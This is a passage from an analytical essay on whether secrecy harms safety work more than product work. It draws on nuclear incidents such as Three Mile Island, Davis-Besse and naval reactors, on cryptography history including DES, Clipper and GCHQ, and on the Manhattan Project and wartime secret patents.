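Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, had reached a similar conclusion by analysing very small leaks. TVA sent his report to B&W in April 1978 and waited nine months for an answer, which Dunn's own unit prepared. Dunn knew about the report and saw that a small part of it raised the same concern he had, but he left the reply to his staff and didn't review it. Apparently this independent support for his warning didn't lead him to check whether the instructions had gone out.

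Michelson also advised a committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. He gave a handwritten copy of his report to a friend on that committee, Jesse Ebersole, who used it to ask about a plant planned for Oregon. The NRC's special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, described what followed in a draft chapter that Denton (1980) sent to a member of the public. In January 1978, an NRC branch chief, Thomas Novak, signed a note instructing reviewers to check that operators of future plants would have proper guidance on stopping the emergency pumps, but the note didn't cover plants already running.

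James Creswell, the NRC's inspector for Davis-Besse, was more persistent. In January 1979 he submitted six concerns through official channels, and in March he took some of them directly to two of the five commissioners. The accident happened later that month.

The Kemeny Commission said that both Dunn's warning at B&W and similar concerns inside the NRC "fell between the cracks". Rogovin's group put more emphasis on how the industry and the NRC examined incidents. Both looked almost entirely for equipment faults and took little interest in what the operators had seen or done. At Davis-Besse the equipment fault was a stuck valve, which engineers could repair, so the incident may have seemed closed.

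A warning passed along a chain of people can easily be lost even if each person is fairly reliable. If it must pass through five people, each with an 80% chance of passing it on, it has only about a one in three chance of arriving. If there were four such warnings and they were independent, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one arrived. But the actual warnings were not independent, because they depended on two organisations that paid little attention to operators.

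### Would the warning have prevented the accident?

The Kemeny Commission concluded that heeding Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident. Harold Denton, who directed the NRC's reactor office, was more cautious. When a commissioner asked what his staff would have done with B&W's analysis, he answered that they would probably have told plants to change their procedures, and that a year would have been enough time (Denton, 1980, *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*). He admitted some uncertainty, since the NRC had paid little attention to procedures before the accident.

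Denton also wrote that the NRC would have given high priority to a formal report from B&W or a power company, and much lower priority to the same facts without their endorsement. An earlier draft of his answer said that an unendorsed warning would not have led to action in time. The final version said that clear information from any source a year ahead would probably have been enough. The draft is easier to believe, because Michelson and Ebersole had raised part of the problem more than a year before the accident and the NRC had responded only for future plants.

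### Caution, liability, boundaries and overload

Commercial caution is the explanation closest to secrecy, but there is little sign that anyone suppressed Kelly's and Dunn's warning to protect sales. The questions that delayed it in August 1978 were technical. Some evidence does point to commercial caution. B&W did not tell customers about nine stuck valves, which is hard to explain as an oversight, and a company that sells reactors has an obvious reason not to publicize their faults. Its internal memos were also private, so no power company could read them and ask what had happened to the new instructions.

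Fear of liability probably had more effect after the accident than before it. Federal rules required manufacturers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, so a completed safety form might have had legal consequences, but neither Kelly nor Dunn gave this as a reason for avoiding the form. After the accident, the plant's owner sued B&W, and the parties settled in 1983 before a court decided who was to blame. Derivan suspects that the official investigators avoided naming B&W's training as the root cause partly because of this lawsuit. He offers no direct evidence, and the Kemeny Commission criticised the company severely. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the plant's operator also claimed four billion dollars from the NRC for not telling it about Davis-Besse, and the NRC rejected the claim. Such claims could encourage regulators to pass on warnings, or make them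 reluctant to put any in writing.

Divided responsibility was the main reason. Dunn was responsible for analysing emergency cooling, but other people wrote the operating instructions, trained the operators and dealt with customers. Everyone who handled the memos could reasonably think that the next step was someone else's job. The RBMK designers' letter of 1984 failed for much the same reason, although it did reach the plants.

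Even if B&W had sent out a warning, Three Mile Island might have been slow to use it. The Kemeny Commission found that the staff who first sorted reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions for choosing the important ones. Passing a report to the right person sometimes took several months, and the person in the training department often didn't read it for several more. Operators had one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. The station had also ignored some of its own experience. Its relief valve had opened after a loss of control power in March 1978, about a year before the accident, and the misleading light was one of the changes made in response.

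Davis-Besse had reported its accident to the NRC, but the report did not say that the operators were wrong to cut the flow. Derivan explains that the report's main author had been in the control room and had the same training as everyone else, so he honestly believed that they had acted correctly. Even a careful reader at Three Mile Island could have missed the main lesson. As with OpenSSL, publication was not enough, because someone with a different view of the event needed to analyse it first.

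### Sharing incidents in confidence

After the accident, the Kemeny Commission called for a systematic review of operating experience. The NRC created an office to analyse event reports and chose Michelson to run it. In December 1979 the American power companies founded their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta.

INPO's staff sort through event reports from every plant, study the important ones, and send all the plants an account of what went wrong and what to change. Teams that include experienced people from other companies later visit each plant and check whether it has made the changes. This system makes someone responsible for each step at which the Davis-Besse warning failed. INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5, and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public.

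The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin every company that owned a nuclear plant, which gave well-run companies a reason to care about badly run ones. Rees describes closed meetings at which INPO's president showed chief executives how their plants compared, embarrassing those with poor ratings in front of people whose opinion they valued. He argues that confidentiality made this possible, because plant staff would speak openly to visiting colleagues only if their remarks wouldn't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

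A public interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, challenged part of this arrangement in court. INPO had been giving the NRC copies of its event analyses on condition that the NRC didn't publish them, and in 1984 the group requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO said that disclosure would make plant workers less frank. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, seven to four. The majority held that the government could withhold commercial information a company had supplied voluntarily if the company didn't normally make it public. The dissenting judges objected that this test largely let the supplier decide what was confidential.

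The candour argument is plausible, because the people who know most about a mistake are often those who made it, and they have the most to lose from publicity. It also has some support from results, since unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the NRC became stricter over the same period and the companies gained experience, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from its confidentiality.

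Unlike Soviet secrecy, INPO's secrecy keeps information from the public but not from anyone who runs a reactor. After Chernobyl, operators from around the world extended the idea by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, which also keeps its plant reviews confidential. Anyone setting up a similar exchange for AI incidents would have to decide who counts as an operator, which is fairly obvious for reactors.

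But keeping ratings confidential prevents neighbours, investors and journalists from using them to put pressure on a plant. Rees doesn't claim that embarrassment among executives is enough. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little success, and in 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on companies knowing that the NRC could step in.

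### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the reactor's steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle for several years and eaten through about 15 cm of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water very quickly, though the emergency systems might well have prevented a meltdown.

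The NRC had publicly warned plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988, and cracks in similar nozzles had appeared in France in 1991 and at other American plants by early 2001, so lack of information was not the main problem. In August 2001 the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked for more time. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to FirstEnergy of an earlier shutdown had influenced the staff.

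FirstEnergy also concealed part of what it knew. Its staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about their inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. This was ordinary secrecy about an incident, and it helped keep the reactor running when it should have been shut down.

INPO's teams had visited the plant regularly while the cavity was growing, so confidential review failed seriously in this case. Public regulation failed too, since the NRC had its own inspectors permanently at the plant. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the company and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on relevant operating experience. The Kemeny Commission had made much the same criticism 23 years earlier.

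INPO responded to the discovery as its founders intended. In November 2002 it sent every plant a detailed account of how managers at Davis-Besse had put production ahead of safety, and asked them to look for the same problem in their own organisations. But the confidentiality that may have made INPO's earlier reviews more candid also prevents outsiders from judging how good they were. The public can read what the NRC's inspectors missed at Davis-Besse, but has no comparable record of what INPO's teams saw there before 2002 or told the company.

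## Have secretive organisations ever done safety work well?

The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and keeps most details of them secret. By its own account, it has never had a reactor accident. At the end of 2024 it was running 97 reactors and had completed more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that the Navy's ships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power. The ships also work very well, so the Navy's record is probably the best evidence against the claim that secrecy harms safety work more than product work.

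### Rickover's methods

Hyman Rickover started the naval reactor programme in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years, with authority from both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. A small headquarters staff has always made every major technical decision about design, purchasing, maintenance and training. It also keeps its own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards, so a shipyard that is running late can't quietly relax a reactor rule.

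Rickover thought that operators had to understand why they were doing something as well as what to do. Operators spend about six months in a classroom and another six training on a working reactor, which they must qualify to operate before they go to sea. They then qualify again on their own ship. The present director still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, as he told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026). The naval reactors also stabilise after a disturbance without immediate action by the crew, whereas an RBMK's power could rise out of control.

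The most thorough published outside check comes from the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress. GAO (1991) examined the programme's two laboratories and its land-based training reactors after allegations of unsafe conditions. Its investigators had full access to classified material and invited more than 4,000 workers at one laboratory and its subcontractors to report problems outside working hours.

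Staff had filed more than 12,000 incident reports on nine training reactors over 247 reactor-years, or about one a week for each reactor. GAO read over 1,700 of them and found no accident that had damaged fuel. Most were trivial. In one, a student pulled out the wrong fuses and the reactor shut itself down. Another, which the programme had classified, described a mild electric shock from a vending machine. Staff who report events this minor are unlikely to ignore a serious recurring fault, such as a relief valve that has stuck open nine times.

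The law exempted the Navy's reactor programme from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the programme asked for reviews anyway. When the NRC worried about how much radiation one training reactor might release in an accident, the programme ordered changes. One laboratory also checked 360 NRC documents about faults in commercial reactor parts and found that 30 applied to its own reactors. The Navy could therefore learn from the open commercial industry while keeping its own work secret, though this secrecy must have limited what the industry could learn in return.

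GAO did find that Navy personnel removing asbestos at a site in New York in 1986 had worked in air that exceeded federal limits, and that both laboratories had old chemical and radioactive contamination. It saw no sign that the programme classified documents to hide its problems, but thought so much secrecy had made the public suspicious.

### How much does a clean record prove?

GAO's review covered reactors on land, and there seems to be no comparable public check of reactors on ships. The official record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. In April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a seawater leak had probably caused electrical faults that shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without enough power to drive itself to the surface. The reactor wasn't at fault in the usual sense, but Rickover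 afterwards changed the procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

The naval record of 7,600 reactor-years without a meltdown is also less surprising than it seems. Large American commercial reactors have had one core meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If naval reactors were equally risky, they would have about a 22% chance of running for 7,600 reactor-years without one. The thousands of incident reports are therefore better evidence of good safety work than the absence of accidents. Together they suggest that the secret programme was at least as safe as the open industry, but not necessarily much safer.

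### The Soviet nuclear navy

Soviet naval reactors were as secret as the US Navy's and much more dangerous. In July 1961 the submarine K-19 lost cooling water from one of its reactors in the North Atlantic. It had no backup cooling system, so the crew built one from spare pipes in a highly radioactive compartment, and eight men died within weeks. In 1968 a reactor accident on K-27, which used liquid metal as its coolant, killed nine. The US Navy had tried a different liquid metal in one submarine in the 1950s and then gone back to water.

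A third accident is the most relevant to secrecy about incidents. In August 1985, workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, were refuelling the submarine K-431 when its reactor lid rose too far and pulled the control rods up with it. The chain reaction ran out of control, and the explosion killed ten people. Workers lifting the reactor lid of another submarine, K-11, had caused a similar but milder accident in 1965. That should have been enough warning, but it isn't clear how many of the people at Chazhma Bay knew about it.

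The US and Soviet navies both ran hundreds of reactors in secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference in their safety records. The Soviet navy was trying to catch up, and it sent submarines to sea with serious defects. The US Department of Energy provides a similar comparison within one country. It shared responsibility for the naval programme and owned the plants that made nuclear weapons, where managers had put production ahead of safety for decades. GAO officials had testified to Congress many times about the department's problems, and in 1991 they said it was a pleasure to describe the naval programme as a "positive program".

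### The Data Encryption Standard

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. The government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many outsiders suspected a backdoor in its eight substitution tables, or S-boxes. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained the design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team had known about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it.

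In this attack, the attacker gets a machine holding the secret key to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits. The machine mixes the same key into both messages, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the attacker can follow the difference, without knowing the key, until it reaches an S-box. There the attacker has to guess which difference will come out. If some differences are much more likely than others, the attacker can find a likely path through the whole cipher and use it to work out the key.

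Under IBM's rules, the best guess at any one S-box is right at most a quarter of the time. The designers also connected the S-boxes so that any path passes through at least 1.6 of them per round on average. An attacker can skip some of the 16 rounds but must get through about 12, which requires about 19 correct guesses. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting them all right is at most one in 4^19, or about one in 275 billion.

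Academics discovered the method about 16 years after the designers working in secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir showed in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, first presented in 1990, that the method could break versions of DES with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key. Their later attack on all 16 rounds was impractical because it needed more than 10^14 chosen messages.

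IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing its reasons would have revealed the attack and ended an advantage the United States had over other countries. Secrecy made sense for an intelligence agency, and the secret work protected DES, but designers elsewhere had to build ciphers without knowing about one of the best ways to break them. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in the late 1980s, and academics soon broke it with methods of this kind.

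The insiders seem to have missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It looks for simple sums of bits that match more or less often than they would by chance. IBM had a rule against this for each single output bit of an S-box, but Matsui combined several output bits. In one S-box, the sum of all four output bits matches a particular input bit for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, when chance would give 32. His attack needed about 2^43 messages, fewer than the differential attack, and the attacker didn't have to choose them. It was still harder to use in practice than trying every key by machine.

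The NSA was less helpful about the length of the key. According to an account quoted by SolarSPELL, an offline digital library, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher against everything except trying all the keys, while pressing the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. The machine that found a DES key in 56 hours in 1998 would have needed about 13 minutes for a 48-bit key and more than a year and a half for a 64-bit one. DES is excellent evidence that experts working in secret can find and fix obscure flaws, but also that they may leave an obvious weakness in place if it suits them. The key length was public, so outsiders could see the problem, and some complained from the start.

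### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

The NSA did even better with Skipjack, the secret cipher it designed for the Clipper chip. It published the design in 1998, and within about a year Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published an attack on all 32 that beats trying every key. A margin of one round would have looked alarmingly small by the standards of the AES contest. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds it needed or been a little lucky.

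The system around the cipher was weaker. The government announced Clipper in 1993 to give the public strong encryption that investigators could still decrypt. Each chip sent a 128-bit field containing a copy of the key for that conversation, encrypted so that only the government could recover it. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had checked the field. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) how to get past this check.

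Blaze had no access to the secret design. As he recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the NSA gave him a card that worked in much the same way and agreed to let him publish what he found. He changed fields one bit at a time, reused old ones and watched which the card accepted. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so an attacker could try about 2^16 random fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The conversation would then have the full protection of Skipjack, but the field would be useless to the government.

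The field had no room for a longer checksum, because the chip's serial number took 32 bits and the encrypted key took 80, leaving 16 for the checksum. A 32-bit checksum would have taken more than five years to defeat at the same speed. NIST (1994) replied that the system had met its basic design objective, and that government researchers had known about the weakness and accepted it because getting round the check took substantial time and trouble. This may be true, although Blaze thinks the NSA designed the system in a hurry. An outsider with a sample card took only a few months to show the public a weakness that the insiders had either missed or not mentioned.

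The flaw harmed wiretappers and would have given users better privacy. In 2011, Blaze believed Skipjack was the only cipher of its kind that the NSA had designed and published, so its strength is little evidence about the ciphers that remain secret.

### Safety faults in nuclear weapons

Engineers working in secret also found serious faults in American nuclear weapons, but took much longer to get the faults fixed. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps needed to explode. Sandia was the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical parts. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety there, wrote in a secret memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo while working on his book *Command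 and Control* (2013).

Newspapers reported the accident within a day, but the public didn't know how close the bomb had come to exploding. In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million for the chance that a weapon would produce a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a fire or crash. Sandia's engineers realised they couldn't show that older weapons met this limit. For example, fire can char a circuit board until it conducts electricity, which could send power to the detonators by a route nobody planned.

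By the early 1970s they had a good solution. A "strong link" blocks power to the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a vital part that fails early in a fire, so the bomb stops working before the heat can defeat the strong link. In 1974 Sandia formally told the government that it should modify or retire the older bombs carried by aircraft. The first weapon with the new system entered service in 1977.

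Schlosser describes how Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer and later vice-president, spent years pressing for changes to the rest of the stockpile. The Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons. A House committee eventually asked three physicists led by Sidney Drell to review the matter. They reported in December 1990 that only about half of the stockpile had the new system. Earlier that year, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had taken one type of missile off bombers on alert because a fire might set off its explosives and scatter plutonium. He did so after press reports and testimony from the heads of the weapons laboratories.

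The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which is the most important fact about its weapon safety, but it's hard to say how much of this was luck. Secrecy didn't stop Sandia's engineers from finding the faults or designing a repair. It did make the faults easier for the Air Force to ignore, because voters living near bomber bases had no way of knowing about them. The Air Force might have delayed anyway, as companies with public safety problems often do, but the quick response in 1990 suggests that publicity helped.

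### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Secrecy can keep safety information from the people doing the work, as it did at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. In a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman said that Emilio Segrè, a colleague from Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way, because nobody had told them it could start a chain reaction.

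According to Feynman, Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb would need and thought the plant would never hold that much at once. They didn't know how far water lowers that amount by slowing the neutrons. A bare ball of highly enriched uranium must weigh about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction, but less than 1 kg can be enough in water. Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and he found dangerous amounts in storage. On advice from Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, he insisted that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. The Army agreed, and the engineers then redesigned parts of the plant themselves.

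Feynman loved a good story and was speaking 30 years later, so he may have embellished the dialogue and some of the details. The danger was real, though. In June 1958 enriched uranium solution at Oak Ridge leaked into a drum with water and started a chain reaction, exposing eight workers to radiation. The staff knew about the hazard by then, so telling people about a danger doesn't guarantee they will avoid it.

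The change at Oak Ridge relaxed compartmentation inside the project, while the Germans and the American public knew no more than before. If Feynman's account is broadly right, the plant became much safer with almost no loss of secrecy about the bomb.

### What do the better cases have in common?

Very able staff seem necessary, as the MIFARE travel card showed, but they aren't enough. Peurifoy and his colleagues at Sandia were excellent engineers and still waited 16 years for action. They could only recommend a repair, not order one as Rickover's headquarters could.

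Rickover's authority was independent of the shipyards and the captains, but not of the programme. The same organisation designed the reactors, trained the operators and enforced the rules, which is close to the arrangement that worked badly in the Soviet Union. It probably worked in the US Navy because a reactor accident would have been a disaster for the programme's own leaders. A serious leak would make the ships less useful, because many of the more than 50 foreign countries and dependencies they visit would refuse them. The directors also go to sea on new submarines during their first trials.

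The NSA's incentives were more mixed. It wanted American banks to have a cipher that foreign spies couldn't break by a clever method, and it worked hard to provide one. It had much less reason to want a key too long for its own computers to crack. The weak ciphers in GSM and TETRA fit the same pattern, because the people who wanted them weak didn't expect to suffer from it.

A handful of cases is weak evidence, especially as anyone can choose these conditions after seeing which programmes succeeded. The same conditions would also help an open organisation. In practice, outsiders can't easily tell whether a secret programme meets them. Mayak and the US Navy's laboratories both said little to the public. Congress sent in investigators who could read everything, and they found that the Navy's laboratories were well run.

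## How much did secrecy cost weapons and product work?

The harm that secrecy did to ciphers and reactors supports the comparative claim only if secrecy harmed product work less. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious place to start, because it compartmentalised information more strictly than any earlier American programme and its scientists complained that this slowed them down.

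### Szilard against Groves

Civilians had introduced compartmentation before General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, though people usually blame him for it. According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body founded in 1940, decided that nobody should receive classified information beyond what their own task required. It wanted to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later thought such a rigid rule hadn't been needed, though he believed it had made the services more willing to share their own secrets at first.

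The physicist Leo Szilard thought the rule had nearly kept the United States from getting the bomb. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), his February notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research, he complained that from autumn 1940 he and Enrico Fermi had too little contact with Harold Urey. Szilard and Fermi were studying chain reactions at Columbia University, and Urey was studying uranium isotope separation there. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but didn't realise that the separated isotope could make a lightweight bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects with each other, realised this, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

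If Szilard was right, compartmentation delayed the Americans by up to nine months at this stage. But they had been free to talk for more than a year before the rule and hadn't made the connection then either. Fermi also seems to have been much more interested in building a reactor than a bomb.

Szilard named two later delays. The War Department chose an engineering firm that the scientists considered unsuitable, which delayed the work by four months. The project's executive committee then moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee to be near production reactors that were never built there, which added another five months. The project took 37 months from the Army's takeover in June 1942 to the first test in July 1945. If all nine months delayed the bomb, the project took about a third longer than necessary. That estimate is probably too high because different parts of the work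 ran in parallel. Szilard blamed both delays mainly on leaders who ignored their scientists, which can also happen in an open project.

Szilard's best example of compartmentation itself is what the Chicago scientists called the "question-answer" game. The chemical company du Pont, which was building plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, might ask Chicago how far apart the reactors had to be for safety. Knowing nothing about the cost, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions and recommend ten miles. Szilard thought they would have given a very different answer if asked to balance safety against waste. Here compartmentation seems to have produced more safety than the project wanted and a slower, more expensive plant, which is the reverse of the historical claim.

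Szilard was well informed but too pessimistic, and he was partly arguing for his own cooling system. He gave the Hanford reactors and the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, but both worked. Du Pont had added room for extra fuel, which kept the first Hanford reactor running when xenon unexpectedly absorbed its neutrons.

Groves defended compartmentation in 1954, at a hearing on the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. He said the leading scientists would have been "frittering from one thing to another" if they had known about the whole project. The historian Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, emphasises that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts. Groves also had factories to build, so he had some reason to fear that new ideas would keep changing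 the plans.

Secrecy also protected the Manhattan Project from people who could have stopped it. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, a companion to his history of American nuclear secrecy, explains that the project's leaders worried about Congress as well as the enemy. The Germans probably couldn't have stopped the project by learning about it, but Congress could have cut its funding or forced a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to attack the budget and air his concerns publicly unless the War Department told him what the money was for. The department refused, and he eventually backed down.

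Keeping Congress out probably saved time, but Congress could have asked about the safety of the plants, as congressional investigators later did at the Navy's reactor laboratories. Secrecy can therefore help product work while harming safety work, even if it never keeps scientists from having a useful conversation.

### Why Los Alamos could talk

Groves first planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion inside the laboratory and accepted that this required tight controls on outside contact, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. His deputy, Edward Condon, thought the rules would still cut the laboratory off from the other sites it depended on. Condon resigned in April 1943, Seidel recounts in *Here's your damned organization chart*, telling Oppenheimer that he was attempting a very difficult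 job "with three hands tied behind your back".

In May, at the physicist Hans Bethe's suggestion, the laboratory started a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it improved morale, and that people who understood the work would better understand the need for secrecy. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, though the Department of Energy describes this information as vital to Los Alamos. Wellerstein reads Oppenheimer's rules of June 1943 as a middle ground between the total exchange of information that most scientists wanted and Groves's "stifling compartmentalization".

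The compromise let Soviet spies at Los Alamos report more than they could have under stricter compartmentation. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed on details of the bomb's design, and neither knew about the other. Stricter rules wouldn't have kept Fuchs from the most important parts, though, because he was working on the design himself.

Groves relaxed the rule at Los Alamos before it did much damage there. He kept it in place at Oak Ridge until a visitor from Los Alamos noticed how the staff planned to handle enriched uranium. Quist reports a later claim, however, that the staff already knew the danger and that their equipment would have been safe.

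Secrecy can also leave a serious product fault hidden for years. In 1940 Szilard and other scientists in the United States agreed not to publish certain results, including a measurement suggesting that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water. Quist reports that they never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. The German project had many other problems and might well have failed anyway, but the error lasted for the rest of the war, and reading one foreign paper could have corrected it.

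### The public-key cipher that Britain kept to itself

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, often by sending a courier. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, showed that in principle they didn't have to share one, because only the receiver needed to hold a secret. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method that was essentially RSA.

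Malcolm Williamson described another method of non-secret encryption in 1974, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. It works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, and the receiver adds a second lock and posts it back. The sender then removes the first lock and returns the box, and the receiver removes the second and opens it. In place of locks, Williamson used calculations with very large numbers, closely related to the later Diffie-Hellman method. The message makes three trips, so the users must transmit three bits for every bit of text.

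GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced RSA the next year. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reports that experts accept GCHQ's claim to have been first. According to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman's published ideas are the foundation for most security protocols in regular use on the internet.

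The inventors at GCHQ lost the most. Ellis died a few weeks before GCHQ disclosed his work. Britain lost the chance to patent the methods and build a business on them, while MIT patented RSA, and RSA's inventors founded the company that became RSA Security. The public lost about six years' use of the general idea and four years' use of RSA, at a time when few computers were connected to each other. After 1977, GCHQ's silence made little difference to anyone who wanted to use the method.

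GCHQ also got surprisingly little from its lead. *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter article, reports that the agency was reluctant to use the method because it wasn't sure it was foolproof, though the article is a weak source for the agency's motives. The doubt would have been reasonable. Williamson had written that his system's security depended on nobody discovering a good algorithm for breaking it, and GCHQ could ask only a few people to look for one. If this doubt is why GCHQ hesitated, secrecy held back the product by limiting the security analysis. The two kinds of loss partly overlap for a cipher, because sensible people won't use one they don't trust.

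Outsiders took much longer, about 16 years, to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, which the designers of DES had kept secret. The comparison fits the historical claim, since differential cryptanalysis is a way to test ciphers and the other secret was a way to build them, but these are only two discoveries.

### What happened to secret patents?

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) provides the best measurements of lost product work. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, to be kept secret. The inventors couldn't receive a patent and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing their inventions. The office cancelled most of the orders together in November 1945.

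Gross identified 8,475 of these applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after 1945. To measure the effect on companies, he compared changes in their patenting after the war with the share of their wartime applications that had been ordered secret. A company that had lost all its applications in a field to secrecy was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than one that had lost almost none, after adjusting for earlier patenting. For small companies the difference was 67 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960, but there was no clear effect on companies with government research contracts.

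Secrecy's effect on later inventions was harder to study, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Other patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as the typical patent of the same type and year. Gross therefore compared secret patents with each other. Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years on average, but barely delayed those filed in 1945. Among companies without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely ever to be cited than those from 1940, relative to non-secret patents of the same type and year. The gap appeared mainly in inventions from three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work without the inventions being permanently forgotten.

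Government contractors' inventions showed no such loss. This may be because contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with people who needed it, especially military suppliers.

Gross also searched du Pont's product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. This suggests that secrecy kept products off the market for a few years, though the evidence comes from only one company.

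These are real losses, and the study is unusually careful about cause and effect. It can't show whether American invention as a whole suffered, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, although the large effect on small companies makes this less likely. Patent citations also don't show whether a secret radar set or chemical process was dangerous to the people who worked with it.

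### Is there a common unit?

We can measure delays to bombs in months and missing inventions in patents, but safety losses appear as rare accidents or as ciphers broken decades later. To compare these losses in money, we would have to put a price on having a bomb a month earlier and on contaminating a village's river. People who agreed on every historical fact could still choose prices that led to opposite conclusions.

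Ratios let us compare secrecy's effects on product and safety work without putting a price on either. If secrecy multiplies the time needed to finish a product by λ_P and the time needed to find a serious flaw by λ_S, the claim is that λ_S is larger than λ_P. Szilard's complaints imply a λ_P of at most about 1.3 for the bomb. Outsiders took more than 25 years to expose the secret cipher TEA1 and about three to warn publicly about the published Dual EC, which gives a λ_S of more than eight. Comparing TEA1 with Rainbow, which was public for 17 years before anyone broke it, lowers λ_S to about 1.5. The projects are too different for dividing their figures to give a reliable estimate.

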